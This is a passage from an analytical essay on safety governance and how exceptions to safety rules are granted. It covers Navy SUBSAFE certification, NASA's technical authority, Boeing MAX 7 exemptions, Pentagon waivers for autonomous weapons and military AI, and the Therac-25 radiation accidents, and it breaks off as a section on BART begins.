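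Inside the boundary, the Navy requires what it calls *objective quality evidence* for design, materials, fabrication and testing. A welder's form, a pressure test result or a record of an approved waiver would count, if signed by the person who did the work. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If the record of a weld is missing, the weld does not count toward certification, no matter how good it is or who made it. The Navy therefore doesn't have to argue over what "confident" means, because an auditor can check whether a record exists.

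Three offices share control. The program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. The technical authority sets the safety requirements and alone may approve a departure from them. It works through *warrant holders*, named engineers with formal authority from the Navy over a technical field. The third office audits the work and checks compliance. When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a certifying official with the other two offices present, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. After the trials, they review the evidence again before the submarine may operate without restrictions.

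The separation is incomplete because the compliance office belongs to the same directorate whose head certifies submarines after major overhauls. But a different directorate has the final say on technical requirements, so an official who is short of money or time cannot simply lower the standard.

Certification also has to be maintained. Workers who open a system inside the boundary must record what they did and restore it to certified condition, and the Navy inspects critical equipment at set intervals. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which compared NASA with the Navy, submarines awaiting recertification after *Thresher* had to observe limits on depth and maneuvers. Such limits are easier to impose than keeping a submarine in port because the Navy can still use the vessel, so officers have less reason to pretend that its certificate is valid. Sullivan gave no example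 of a submarine that had lost its certificate, so it is hard to judge how strictly the Navy applies the rule today.

Auditors examine a sample of the evidence for each submarine. They also periodically audit the organizations that do the work, including contractors, shipyards and Navy headquarters. Every year, staff watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while an instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened.

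These measures did not keep safety standards from slipping. In the mid-1980s audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed. A senior review group found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy had made the compliance office independent only in September 1985, 22 years after the program began, partly in response to such concerns. This is one of the few cases where an organization noticed its safety standards slipping and corrected the problem without a disaster of its own, although Sullivan says the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 added urgency.

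### What the loss record can prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified. When Sullivan testified, the Navy had never lost a certified submarine, and Naval Sea Systems Command has since repeated the claim.

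Luck is a poor explanation for the improvement. At the old rate, the Navy would have expected *m* = 40/3, or about 13.3 losses in 40 years. If losses occur independently, the chance of one or none is

e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) ≈ 0.00002, or about one in 43,000.

It is harder to show that SUBSAFE was responsible. The Navy reasonably sets *Scorpion* aside, partly because the evidence suggests that the program would not have prevented its loss. But the same test should apply to the 16 earlier losses, which were from all causes except combat. If SUBSAFE could have prevented only four of them, the Navy would have expected 3.3 such losses in 40 years without the program, and the chance of seeing none by luck is about 4 percent. If SUBSAFE could have prevented only two, the chance rises to 19 percent. Submarine design and training also changed greatly over these decades, and a before-and-after comparison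 cannot separate their effects from SUBSAFE's.

The Navy went 40 years without losing a certified submarine. By the rule of three, that record gives 95% confidence only that such losses happen less than once every 13 years on average. Even that estimate is too optimistic, because the Navy needed time to certify its fleet and so had fewer certified submarines in the early years.

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the Navy's submarine safety program "wildly successful," and Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, gives it a chapter in *Engineering a Safer World* as an example of success. They are probably right that it works, but the problems auditors found in the 1980s are better evidence than the count of losses, because they show the program catching the kind of fault it was designed to catch.

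### NASA before *Columbia*

NASA knew about SUBSAFE before it lost *Columbia*. A NASA team began studying the program in August 2002 and reported its findings on December 20, according to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). Six weeks later, *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch.

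The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. According to *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the board's report, the shuttle budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA had repeatedly taken money from the shuttle to cover overruns on the International Space Station, and it had outsourced some of its safety oversight. It was also under a deadline, which the board considered artificial, to deliver a section of the station called Node 2 in February 2004. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) recall in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that managers gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch. In *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, Cowing (2003) reports that Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, said every manager denied there was schedule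 pressure and every worker reported it.

NASA had a safety organization that could in principle challenge the shuttle program. But the program decided how much safety work to buy from it, so the safety staff's jobs depended on the program they were checking. At the Johnson Space Center, one manager held safety roles for the center, the shuttle program and headquarters at once. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that he was supposed to independently assess his own activities.

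Outsiders had pointed this out for years. After *Challenger*, the presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. In 1990 government auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's field centers got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, but NASA still did not centralize the funding. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of "three keys" needed to approve a launch. This would have worked much like the Navy's system.

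### What the board asked for

The board concluded that the shuttle program should not control both its schedule and its safety requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority that, like the Navy's, would control all waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

The board also wanted this authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. Over 22 years of flights, NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue, the same normalization of deviance that preceded *Challenger*. A manager who cannot waive a requirement can still get around it by deciding that nothing unusual has happened. A veto over waivers would therefore have done little about the foam unless the same people could also revisit how the strikes were classified.

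The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center free of schedule and cost pressure, verifies launches for the US Air Force by independently checking each rocket. The board cited a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches the corporation verified, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Verification may explain only part of this gap, because the two groups may also have used different rockets and had different budgets.

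The board required NASA to produce a detailed plan for the new authority before the next launch, but did not require the authority itself to be in place by then.

### What NASA built and then rebuilt

NASA at first followed the Navy's model closely. The chief engineer appointed warrant holders for major systems, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and for engineering disciplines across the agency. A headquarters fund paid for their work, and they did not report to program managers. On questions of human safety, warrant holders and program managers had equal standing, and either side could take a dispute to headquarters.

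NASA's old habits were still strong. Seven members of the group that monitored the agency's return to flight gave their own observations in Crippen, Daniel and colleagues' *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (2005). They described mandatory tasks that became "goals" when they proved difficult, much as standards had in the Navy 20 years earlier. At a review in February 2005, a senior manager said that "Items don't have to be certified to fly," and nobody at the table objected. Engineers on the fuel tank project listed gaps in the tank's certification in a single document to avoid requesting waivers.

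By early 2006 NASA's new administrator, Michael Griffin, was replacing the warrant holders. He moved technical authority into the agency's existing engineering departments, which reported through the directors of its field centers instead of through the programs. NASA attributed its wider 2005 reorganization to the demands of a new plan to return to the Moon. It moved technical authority partly because people were confused about which requirements the technical side owned, and partly because it wanted the departments that did the engineering to take responsibility for it, with a chief engineer on each project.

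Griffin kept the basic separation. In a column from about 2007, *The Role of Governance*, he argued that program managers want to finish on time and within budget while engineers want to do things perfectly, and that one side will always dominate unless the two have separate chains of command. Before each flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were adequate, the program manager would certify that the program had met them, and the safety office would certify that the manager had complied.

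But the board had wanted an authority with no connection to cost or schedule, and center directors don't fully meet that standard. Although they do not run the shuttle's budget, they presumably want their centers to keep winning work from programs. The new system also let objectors appeal a decision but not veto it, and NASA soon had to use the appeal process.

In July 2005, on the first flight after the *Columbia* accident, foam again came off the tank and narrowly missed *Discovery*'s wing. Early the next year, the news report *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described an agency in a hurry again, trying to finish the space station by 2010 and delivering a redesigned tank to the launch site before completing its tests. The program decided to launch, but the technical side appealed over concerns about foam on another part of the tank. The dispute reached Griffin, who approved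 the launch. *Discovery* flew in July 2006 and returned safely.

Griffin thought the process had worked well. In one respect it had, because he heard the objection and took responsibility for overruling it. Before *Challenger*, the top officials did not know that anyone had imposed a launch constraint. But Griffin was also responsible for finishing the station and retiring the shuttle by 2010, so the person making the final decision had a deadline to meet. One safe flight does not show that he judged the risk correctly.

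The arrangement has lasted longer than the post-*Challenger* reforms did. In 2018 an internal review proposed narrowing technical authority, then dropped the idea after receiving comments and kept technical authority's independent funding, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). NASA's governance policy of December 2023 still includes technical authority.

### What another organization could copy

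The freight yard could adopt the Navy's division of powers fairly cheaply. The parent company would appoint a safety engineer and pay the salary from a budget that does not change when the spotters leave. The yard's manager could propose running without spotters but could not approve it. The engineer's boss could not approve it either if that person was responsible for the yard's profits. The engineer could still grant an exception, as the Navy's technical authority can, but would gain nothing from the $500,000 a month.

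The veto should cover a short list of conditions that protect people on foot. An engineer who could block any change in the yard would soon become a second manager, and the company would look for ways around the veto. A short list also makes it practical to require objective evidence, because someone has to collect and keep a record for every item.

Some features of SUBSAFE would be harder to reproduce. Dulac and colleagues criticize researchers for drawing general lessons from aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people understand the technology almost completely and safety is usually the main goal. The shuttle was very different. After two decades, engineers still did not understand the foam problem, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force, compared with just over 4,000 highly critical components in total.

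Their argument concerns aircraft carriers and control towers, but part of it applies to submarines. A Navy inspector knows what a sound weld looks like, so a signed test record is good evidence that a pipe will hold. No such record could have shown that the foam would stay on the shuttle's tank. Likewise, paperwork on every part of a driverless truck would not show that the truck recognizes a person crouching behind a trailer. The yard would also need trial data, which its safety engineer would have to judge.

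Submarine technology also changes slowly enough for the Navy to keep its safety paperwork current. The Navy revised its SUBSAFE criteria 37 times in the first 11 years and later adapted the program to submarines with electronic steering controls. But a truck company may update its software every few weeks. It would have to renew the safety evidence for each update or let someone decide which updates are too small to require it, and the safety engineer should make that decision too.

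The Navy also has the advantage of being the only customer for its submarines. A shipyard that dislikes the rules cannot sell the vessel to someone else, and no commercial rival gains when the Navy restricts a submarine to shallow water. A truck company may be tempted to look for a less strict customer, or to keep its trucks running so that rivals don't gain. But the lack of commercial rivals cannot fully explain the Navy's record. NASA stopped launching private satellites after *Challenger*, so the shuttle no longer competed for commercial customers, and NASA still lost *Columbia*.

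Separate funding can also run short. The board found SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures," but Sullivan told Congress two months later that staff cuts made him worry about the Navy's ability to oversee submarine work. The Navy had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but had only 300 more overall. A company that promises its safety engineer a veto should also promise enough staff to examine the evidence, and say who can cut the budget for that staff.

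## Granting and refusing exceptions

Even SUBSAFE lets the Navy's technical authority depart from a requirement, because nobody who writes a safety rule can foresee every case. A safety commitment therefore needs a procedure for exceptions, and the organization should write it before anyone wants an exception.

Suppose the freight yard's vice president asks to run without spotters through a six-week holiday peak, which would save about $750,000. The pledge should name the person who can agree to this, preferably the yard's independent safety engineer. It should also list the acceptable grounds. "Urgent business need" is too broad because it would apply every December, whereas an ice storm that makes the lanes unsafe to walk would justify an exception for only a few days. The exception needs an end date, after which the spotters return unless the engineer approves a new request. The union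 should hear about the plan before it takes effect, while it can still object. While the spotters are away, the yard needs other protection, such as keeping people on foot out of the lanes and holding the trucks to walking pace.

Temporary protection also affects how long an exception lasts. Slow trucks move fewer trailers, so the firm has a reason to bring the spotters back. When an exception has no drawback for its holder, people tend to keep it. NASA waived its launch constraint on the O-rings six times in a row, and the single-pilot exemptions for Cessna Citations lasted 40 years.

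### The MAX 7's engine inlets

In aviation, a waiver of a design rule is called an exemption. The manufacturer must explain why the exemption would serve the public interest, and either why it would not reduce safety or how the aircraft would be equally safe by other means. The FAA normally publishes the request and invites comments before deciding.

In late 2023 Boeing requested an exemption for the MAX 7, the smallest version of the 737 MAX. The aircraft sends hot air to the inlet at the front of each engine to keep ice from forming. Flight tests had shown that this system could overheat the inlet if pilots left it on in dry air for more than about five minutes. The inlet could then weaken and break apart. The FAA warned that debris might hit passengers in window seats, or damage the wing or tail badly enough for pilots to lose control. In 2018 a passenger on an older 737 had died after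 debris from a failed engine broke a window.

The MAX 8 and MAX 9 had the same problem and were already carrying passengers. In August 2023 the FAA ordered their pilots to switch the system off within five minutes of leaving icing conditions. Boeing wanted to certify the MAX 7 on the same terms until May 31, 2026, while it designed a permanent fix.

Boeing's request for an exception had an end date, public notice and a temporary safeguard, which is more than many exceptions have. But the safeguard depended on pilots remembering to flip a switch, with no alert to remind them. A pilots' union objected to relying on memory. Boeing had also relied on pilots to catch the failures of MCAS, the software behind the two MAX crashes.

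Boeing argued that an inlet failure was extremely improbable, noting that the MAX had flown about 6.5 million hours without losing inlet parts to overheating. By the rule of three, that record gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below one in 2.2 million hours. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours, more than 400 times stricter. The flight record could not show that the MAX met this limit, so Boeing's case had to rest on engineering analysis and on how reliably pilots would follow the five-minute rule.

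More than a thousand MAX 8s and MAX 9s were flying with the same flaw, so Boeing could reasonably argue that adding a few dozen MAX 7s would increase the total risk only slightly. However, an uncertified airliner earns almost nothing, so an exemption that let the MAX 7 earn as much as any other airliner would have weakened Boeing's reason to fix the flaw quickly.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9. The accident was unrelated to the inlets, but it made Boeing's safety record national news, and Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee, urged the FAA to reject the exemption request. Boeing withdrew it on January 29, saying it was still confident that the exemption followed established FAA processes. Nothing about the inlets had changed that month, and the FAA never ruled. The safety threshold held because asking for an exception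 had become too embarrassing, and another regulator would find it hard to reproduce those circumstances.

At the time, Boeing expected a fix within about a year. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, 30 months after the withdrawal. The FAA (2026) said it had first required a redesigned anti-ice system that prevents the inlet from overheating, and changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. Boeing (2026) described more than 1,000 hours of flight and ground testing in a program that began in 2018.

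Boeing does not appear to have published a separate figure for the cost of the delay. It had about 35 finished MAX 7s and MAX 10s in storage at the end of 2024. If each was worth $50 million and Boeing's cost of capital was 7 percent a year, holding them cost about $120 million a year, or $300 million over the 30 months. This rough estimate leaves out the redesign, the work of updating the stored aircraft, and the cost to Southwest Airlines, which had to keep flying older 737s that burn more fuel. On the other hand, it attributes the whole delay to the anti-ice system, although the FAA was also requiring other changes.

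The exemption would have expired two months before the FAA approved the redesign. If the work had taken as long with the MAX 7 in service, Boeing would have needed an extension. The FAA would then have had to grant it or ground aircraft that airlines had already scheduled, and an end date protects people only if the regulator is prepared to enforce it.

### A deadline only Congress could move

The FAA could have granted the anti-ice exemption because it had written the rule. It could not waive a second requirement blocking the MAX 7, which Congress had set by law. The aircraft certification law of December 2020 barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 27, 2022. The FAA had waived that requirement for the first MAX. The 737 still lacked such a system, and neither the MAX 7 nor the larger MAX 10 would be certified by the deadline.

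Boeing therefore had to ask Congress to change the law. It argued that pilots who switched between versions of the MAX would be safer with the same cockpit in each. Its chief executive had also suggested that the company might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of people killed in the two crashes opposed any change. The common-cockpit argument has some merit, since a pilot used to one set of alerts could misread another in an emergency. But the same argument would apply to every future 737, so the design would never have to change.

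Congress lifted the deadline for both aircraft in a spending bill that the president signed on December 29, 2022. In return, it required two additions to every MAX. One is a computed estimate of the angle of attack, which provides a check on the two physical sensors. (Boeing managers had rejected a similar check on airspeed in 2013.) The other lets pilots silence a false stall or overspeed warning. In both crashes, a false stall warning shook the captain's control column while the crew struggled with MCAS.

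New MAX aircraft must have these additions from one year after the MAX 10 is certified, and airlines must have them on all their existing MAXs within three years of that certification. In August 2026 Boeing was still working to certify the MAX 10, so neither deadline had a date yet, though Boeing had delivered more than 2,300 MAX aircraft by the end of June. The FAA required updated crew alerts on the MAX 7 but did not specify whether they included both additions. If the FAA certified the MAX 10 at the end of 2026, airlines would have until the end of 2029 to finish the upgrades, seven years after Congress lifted the original deadline.

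Congress got something in exchange for this exception, which regulators often don't. But it tied the upgrades to a date that depends partly on Boeing. Each month the MAX 10 is delayed gives airlines another month to fly the existing aircraft without the upgrades. Congress could have avoided this by setting a fixed deadline, with an earlier one if the MAX 10 was ready sooner.

The two MAX cases show the difference between statutory requirements and internal ones. A statute binds an agency until lawmakers change it, usually in public and with opponents able to vote. An organization can relax its own policy whenever the responsible official signs a new one. Federal regulations fall in between, because the agency that issues them can change them, but only through a public procedure. Statutes are not always better, because they are slow to correct when they are wrong, and lawmakers also worry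 about jobs and campaign donors. But a statute at least stops the person under production pressure from granting the exception alone.

### Waivers for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy first issued in 2012. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy doesn't prohibit these weapons, contrary to many news reports. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

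The current edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) adds a senior review to the usual testing. Three top officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development and again before troops use it. For the second approval, they must verify that the system works in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it, that operators can understand it and switch it off, and that engineers can quickly correct unintended behavior.

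Several kinds of weapon are exempt. One is a system that defends a base or ship against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably qualify, although Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Another is a *semi-autonomous* weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon can fall into this category because of how the military intends to use it, even if its software could do more. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons capable of full autonomy are semi-autonomous only because of policy. Commanders need approval to use them autonomously, but switching modes may require only a change to a software setting.

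For weapons that do need the review, any of the responsible officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it "in cases of urgent military need." The waiver removes the senior review but leaves the directive's testing requirements in place. The case for a waiver is strong, because if an enemy starts using a new kind of drone against American troops, three senior officials should not hold up a defense for months. But the directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require extra precautions while it is in force.

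The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI and national security, is a useful comparison. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, but lets agency heads make exceptions.

| | MAX 7 exemption, as requested | Autonomous weapons waiver | Exception to keep an AI contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FAA | Deputy secretary of defense | Head of the agency |
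| Grounds | Public interest, with no loss of safety | Urgent military need | Necessary for national security |
| Time limit | May 31, 2026 | None | One year |
| Who hears of it | The public, beforehand | Congress, within 30 days afterward | Two White House advisers, within 30 days afterward |
| Precautions meanwhile | Five-minute limit on the anti-ice system | None beyond normal testing | Risk mitigation and enhanced oversight |

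An agency can keep a disfavored software supplier for at most a year before it has to justify the exception again, while a weapon could operate under a waiver indefinitely.

Very little is known about how the Pentagon has used the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for those that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver a significant loophole. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department was still sharing little in mid-2026. Secrecy about a weapon's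 abilities is understandable, but an enemy would learn very little from the number of waivers.

Congress has responded with three reporting laws. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and must report each year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since December 2025, it must also notify them of each waiver within 30 days of issuing it. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA's text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

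The committees can't stop a waiver they are told about only afterward, and the weapon may have been in combat for a month before they hear of it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the Pentagon also doesn't have to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than first estimated. They recommend requiring notice of extensions and regular updates on waivers without an end date. Still, officials now have to give a written reason to people outside the department, who can hold hearings and cut the program's budget.

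### When delay counts as the danger

On January 9, 2026, three weeks after the waiver law took effect, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a strategy to make the military "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). The memo orders the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. The memo sets no grounds, time limits or reporting duties for those waivers, and it lists testing and certification policies among the possible "blockers" to remove.

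Directive 3000.09 is a non-statutory requirement, and the memo does not exempt it. The directive reserves waivers of the senior review for the deputy secretary, so the board may not have the authority to grant one. If the board did grant one, the Pentagon could argue that it need not notify Congress, because the law covers waivers "under" the directive. Congress could close this possible gap by requiring notice whenever a weapon skips the review, no matter who allowed it.

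The deputy secretary also has an interest in the outcome. Under the strategy, that office receives monthly reports on how quickly seven leading projects are deploying AI. One of those projects is developing AI agents for military decisions up to and including "kill chain execution," the last steps of an attack. The reports may be good management, but they give the person who rules on safety waivers a regular measure of speed. The strategy also requires measures of usage, military impact and the objectivity of AI models, but no comparable measure of safety.

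Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. His argument has some merit. Newer models are often more reliable as well as more capable, so an old model can be the more dangerous choice. An enemy that adapts faster can also kill soldiers whose equipment passed every test.

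The balance depends on the task, but the strategy assumes the same balance throughout. A model that drafts supply reports can probably go into use within 30 days, since people can catch most of its mistakes. A model that helps choose targets needs much more evidence. One copy running day and night for 30 days logs 720 hours. If it makes no serious errors in that time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that such errors happen less than once in 240 hours. Running a hundred copies in parallel could lower this to once in 24,000 hours, so software can be tested quickly. But the figure means little unless the tests resemble combat, and realistic tests need troops, ranges and the staff of a weapons test office that Hegseth had recently cut.

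Basumallik and colleagues criticize the strategy for seemingly putting speed above everything else. They note that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to weigh the consequences of delay against security risks when it writes security standards for AI contractors, but they doubt it will do so rigorously without pressure from lawmakers. Congress also ordered a standard method for assessing AI models, but it isn't due until June 2027, when models may have been arriving on the 30-day schedule for more than a year. The Pentagon is required to assess only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool used by a small team could be exempt.

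Under the strategy, officials must also require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products, which removes limits a supplier might have set in its contract. If the board can also waive the department's own rules, statutes become the main remaining constraint, and few of them address how much testing an AI model needs.

Hegseth later applied the same thinking to defenses against drones. In a September 28 memo, he told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks and identified safety reviews as one of the bottlenecks, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. In a corrected version in November, he told senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’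 of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

Recording the losses from a refusal corrects an imbalance. A reviewer who approves a faulty weapon may be blamed for it, while few people will ever trace a successful drone attack to a delayed approval. But the reported instructions do not ask officials to record the harm from approving something too early. In the freight yard, the equivalent would be requiring the safety engineer to report the lost $750,000 if she refused the holiday request, without requiring anyone to estimate the injuries if she agreed. A fairer rule would require both estimates for every decision and a later check of them against what happened.

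Under the September memo, the task force will also keep a shared library of hazard assessments and approved precautions, so reviewers at each base will not have to repeat the same work. This is a better way to save time because it can shorten a review without lowering its standard.

### The overdue update

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The Department of War's public list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 edition in mid-August. No new edition appears to have become public by early December. The department could have issued one without publishing it, so it is unknown whether or how the directive has changed.

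The order tells agencies, only in general terms, to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems that people can monitor and correct. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision schedule before the annual review. Regular revision would help the policy keep up with the technology, as Senator Mike Rounds argues it must, but would also give officials a yearly chance to loosen a requirement that had become inconvenient.

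In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He warned that hastily fielded weapons could attack American troops by mistake, and that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger such incidents. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition at the Pentagon, was less concerned. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys, but he wanted Congress to codify the human role in decisions to use force.

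The Pentagon's directive requires human judgment about how and when to use a weapon, but as the Congressional Research Service explains, a person does not have to control the weapon manually or approve each target. A defense official made the policy sound stricter than it is by telling NOTUS that under the directive, a human operator had always been "in the loop."

In mid-2026 both houses of Congress were drafting rules for the 2027 defense bill. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require it to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force. The Senate version is more detailed and would turn some of the directive's testing requirements into law. But Basumallik and colleagues found that it does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one. They suggest that Congress could write the directive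 into law, keep a way to make exceptions, and have the law expire after a year or two so that lawmakers must revisit it. Congress could also put a time limit on each waiver. If the military still needed the weapon after six months, the deputy secretary would have to explain why the weapon had not yet been reviewed.

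## Keeping backups until the automation has proved itself: medical machines and railways

A firm that removes a backup usually means the change to be permanent, because the backup is what costs money. In the freight yard, for example, the entire saving comes from no longer paying the spotters. An exception is different because whoever grants it usually expects the old safeguard to return.

By the time the firm wants to remove the spotters, it will probably have a good safety record to point to. But the trucks and the spotters produced that record together. Suppose the trucks make *m* dangerous errors per 100,000 hours, and the spotters catch a fraction *c* of them before anyone gets hurt. The yard then records

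*m*(1 − *c*)

injuries per 100,000 hours. The yard's baseline of one injury fits trucks that make two dangerous errors while the spotters catch half of them. It fits equally well trucks that make 20 while the spotters catch 95 percent. Without spotters, the first yard would have four serious injuries a year and the second would have 40, yet nobody could tell the two apart from their injury records.

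The more errors a backup catches, the less we can learn about the automation from a clean safety record. A longer clean record doesn't remove this *masking effect*. After 300,000 hours without an injury, the rule of three puts the injury rate with spotters below one per 100,000 hours. But if the spotters catch 95 percent of errors, the trucks could still be making almost one dangerous error per 5,000 hours.

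The yard's trial requires counting the times a spotter steps in. This count gives only a rough estimate of *c*, because a careful spotter stops a truck before anyone can know whether it would have braked by itself. Safety drivers in test cars create the same problem.

### The Therac-25's missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. It treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using a beam about a hundred times stronger than the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the machine fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous overdose.

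AECL's earlier machines guarded against this with *interlocks*, devices that block an action while conditions are unsafe. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for many of these protections, and reused some of that software from the older machines (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without explaining the figure.

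Two software faults then became dangerous. The first could occur when an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. If she finished within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software registered only part of the change. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

The second fault involved a counter that controlled whether the software checked the equipment's position. The software ran the check whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could fire the beam with the turntable out of place.

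At least the first fault was also in the Therac-20. After the accidents, a physicist in Chicago learned of the fault and realized why his students kept blowing fuses on their Therac-20 when they typed unusual sequences. The software had been making the same mistake, and the hardware had been shutting off the beam. Nobody had recognized the blown fuses as evidence of a software fault, so the software was reused in the Therac-25 with an apparently good record that had depended on hardware the new machine lacked.

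Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. A normal single treatment was around 200 rads, while several of these patients received more than 10,000.

| Date | Place | What happened to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
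| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November | Suspected a faulty switch and modified the machines |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Burns and a minor lasting disability | Ruled out both a malfunction and an operator error |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Died five months later | Could not reproduce the fault; suggested an electric shock |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault after the hospital showed how |
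| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Died in April | Found the second software fault |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL said its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it admitted it was not sure of the cause. The Yakima machine had received those modifications in September 1985, three months before it first burned a patient, according to Leveson and Turner. AECL nevertheless wrote to the hospital that the injury "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25."

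AECL's quality assurance manager also told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 fault-free hours would have shown only that a fault occurred less than once in 900 hours.

AECL's first remedy after the Tyler accidents was to tell hospitals to remove the cap from the "up" key so that operators could not edit an entry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered this inadequate. It declared the machine defective in May 1986 and spent more than a year negotiating a list of corrections. After the second Yakima accident, hospitals were told to stop routine treatment until AECL had made the corrections. The final plan included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam after a single pulse, and an independent device to check the turntable's position. An outside consultant had recommended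 such a device after the Hamilton accident. AECL also had to correct the software, and operators could no longer resume treatment with one keystroke after a fault in the dose.

The evidence that AECL was saving money on interlocks when it built the Therac-25 is weak. There is much better evidence that the company sincerely believed its software was safe. Leveson and Turner remark that companies were increasingly deciding that hardware backups were "not worth the expense," or trusting software more than hardware, but they were describing a trend, and they cite no document in which AECL weighed the cost of an interlock against the risk. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so little is known about how AECL managed the software's development.

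A rule requiring AECL to keep backups could have helped, whatever its motive for removing them. If AECL had kept the interlocks on the new machine and investigated every time one tripped, a blown fuse would probably have led it to the editing fault. But the interlocks would have had to be independent of the software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

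### BART's automatic train control

Regulators had to add a backup to the Therac-25 after patients were hurt. California's regulator did something similar with Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system around San Francisco, but the backup reduced the service that automation was supposed to provide.

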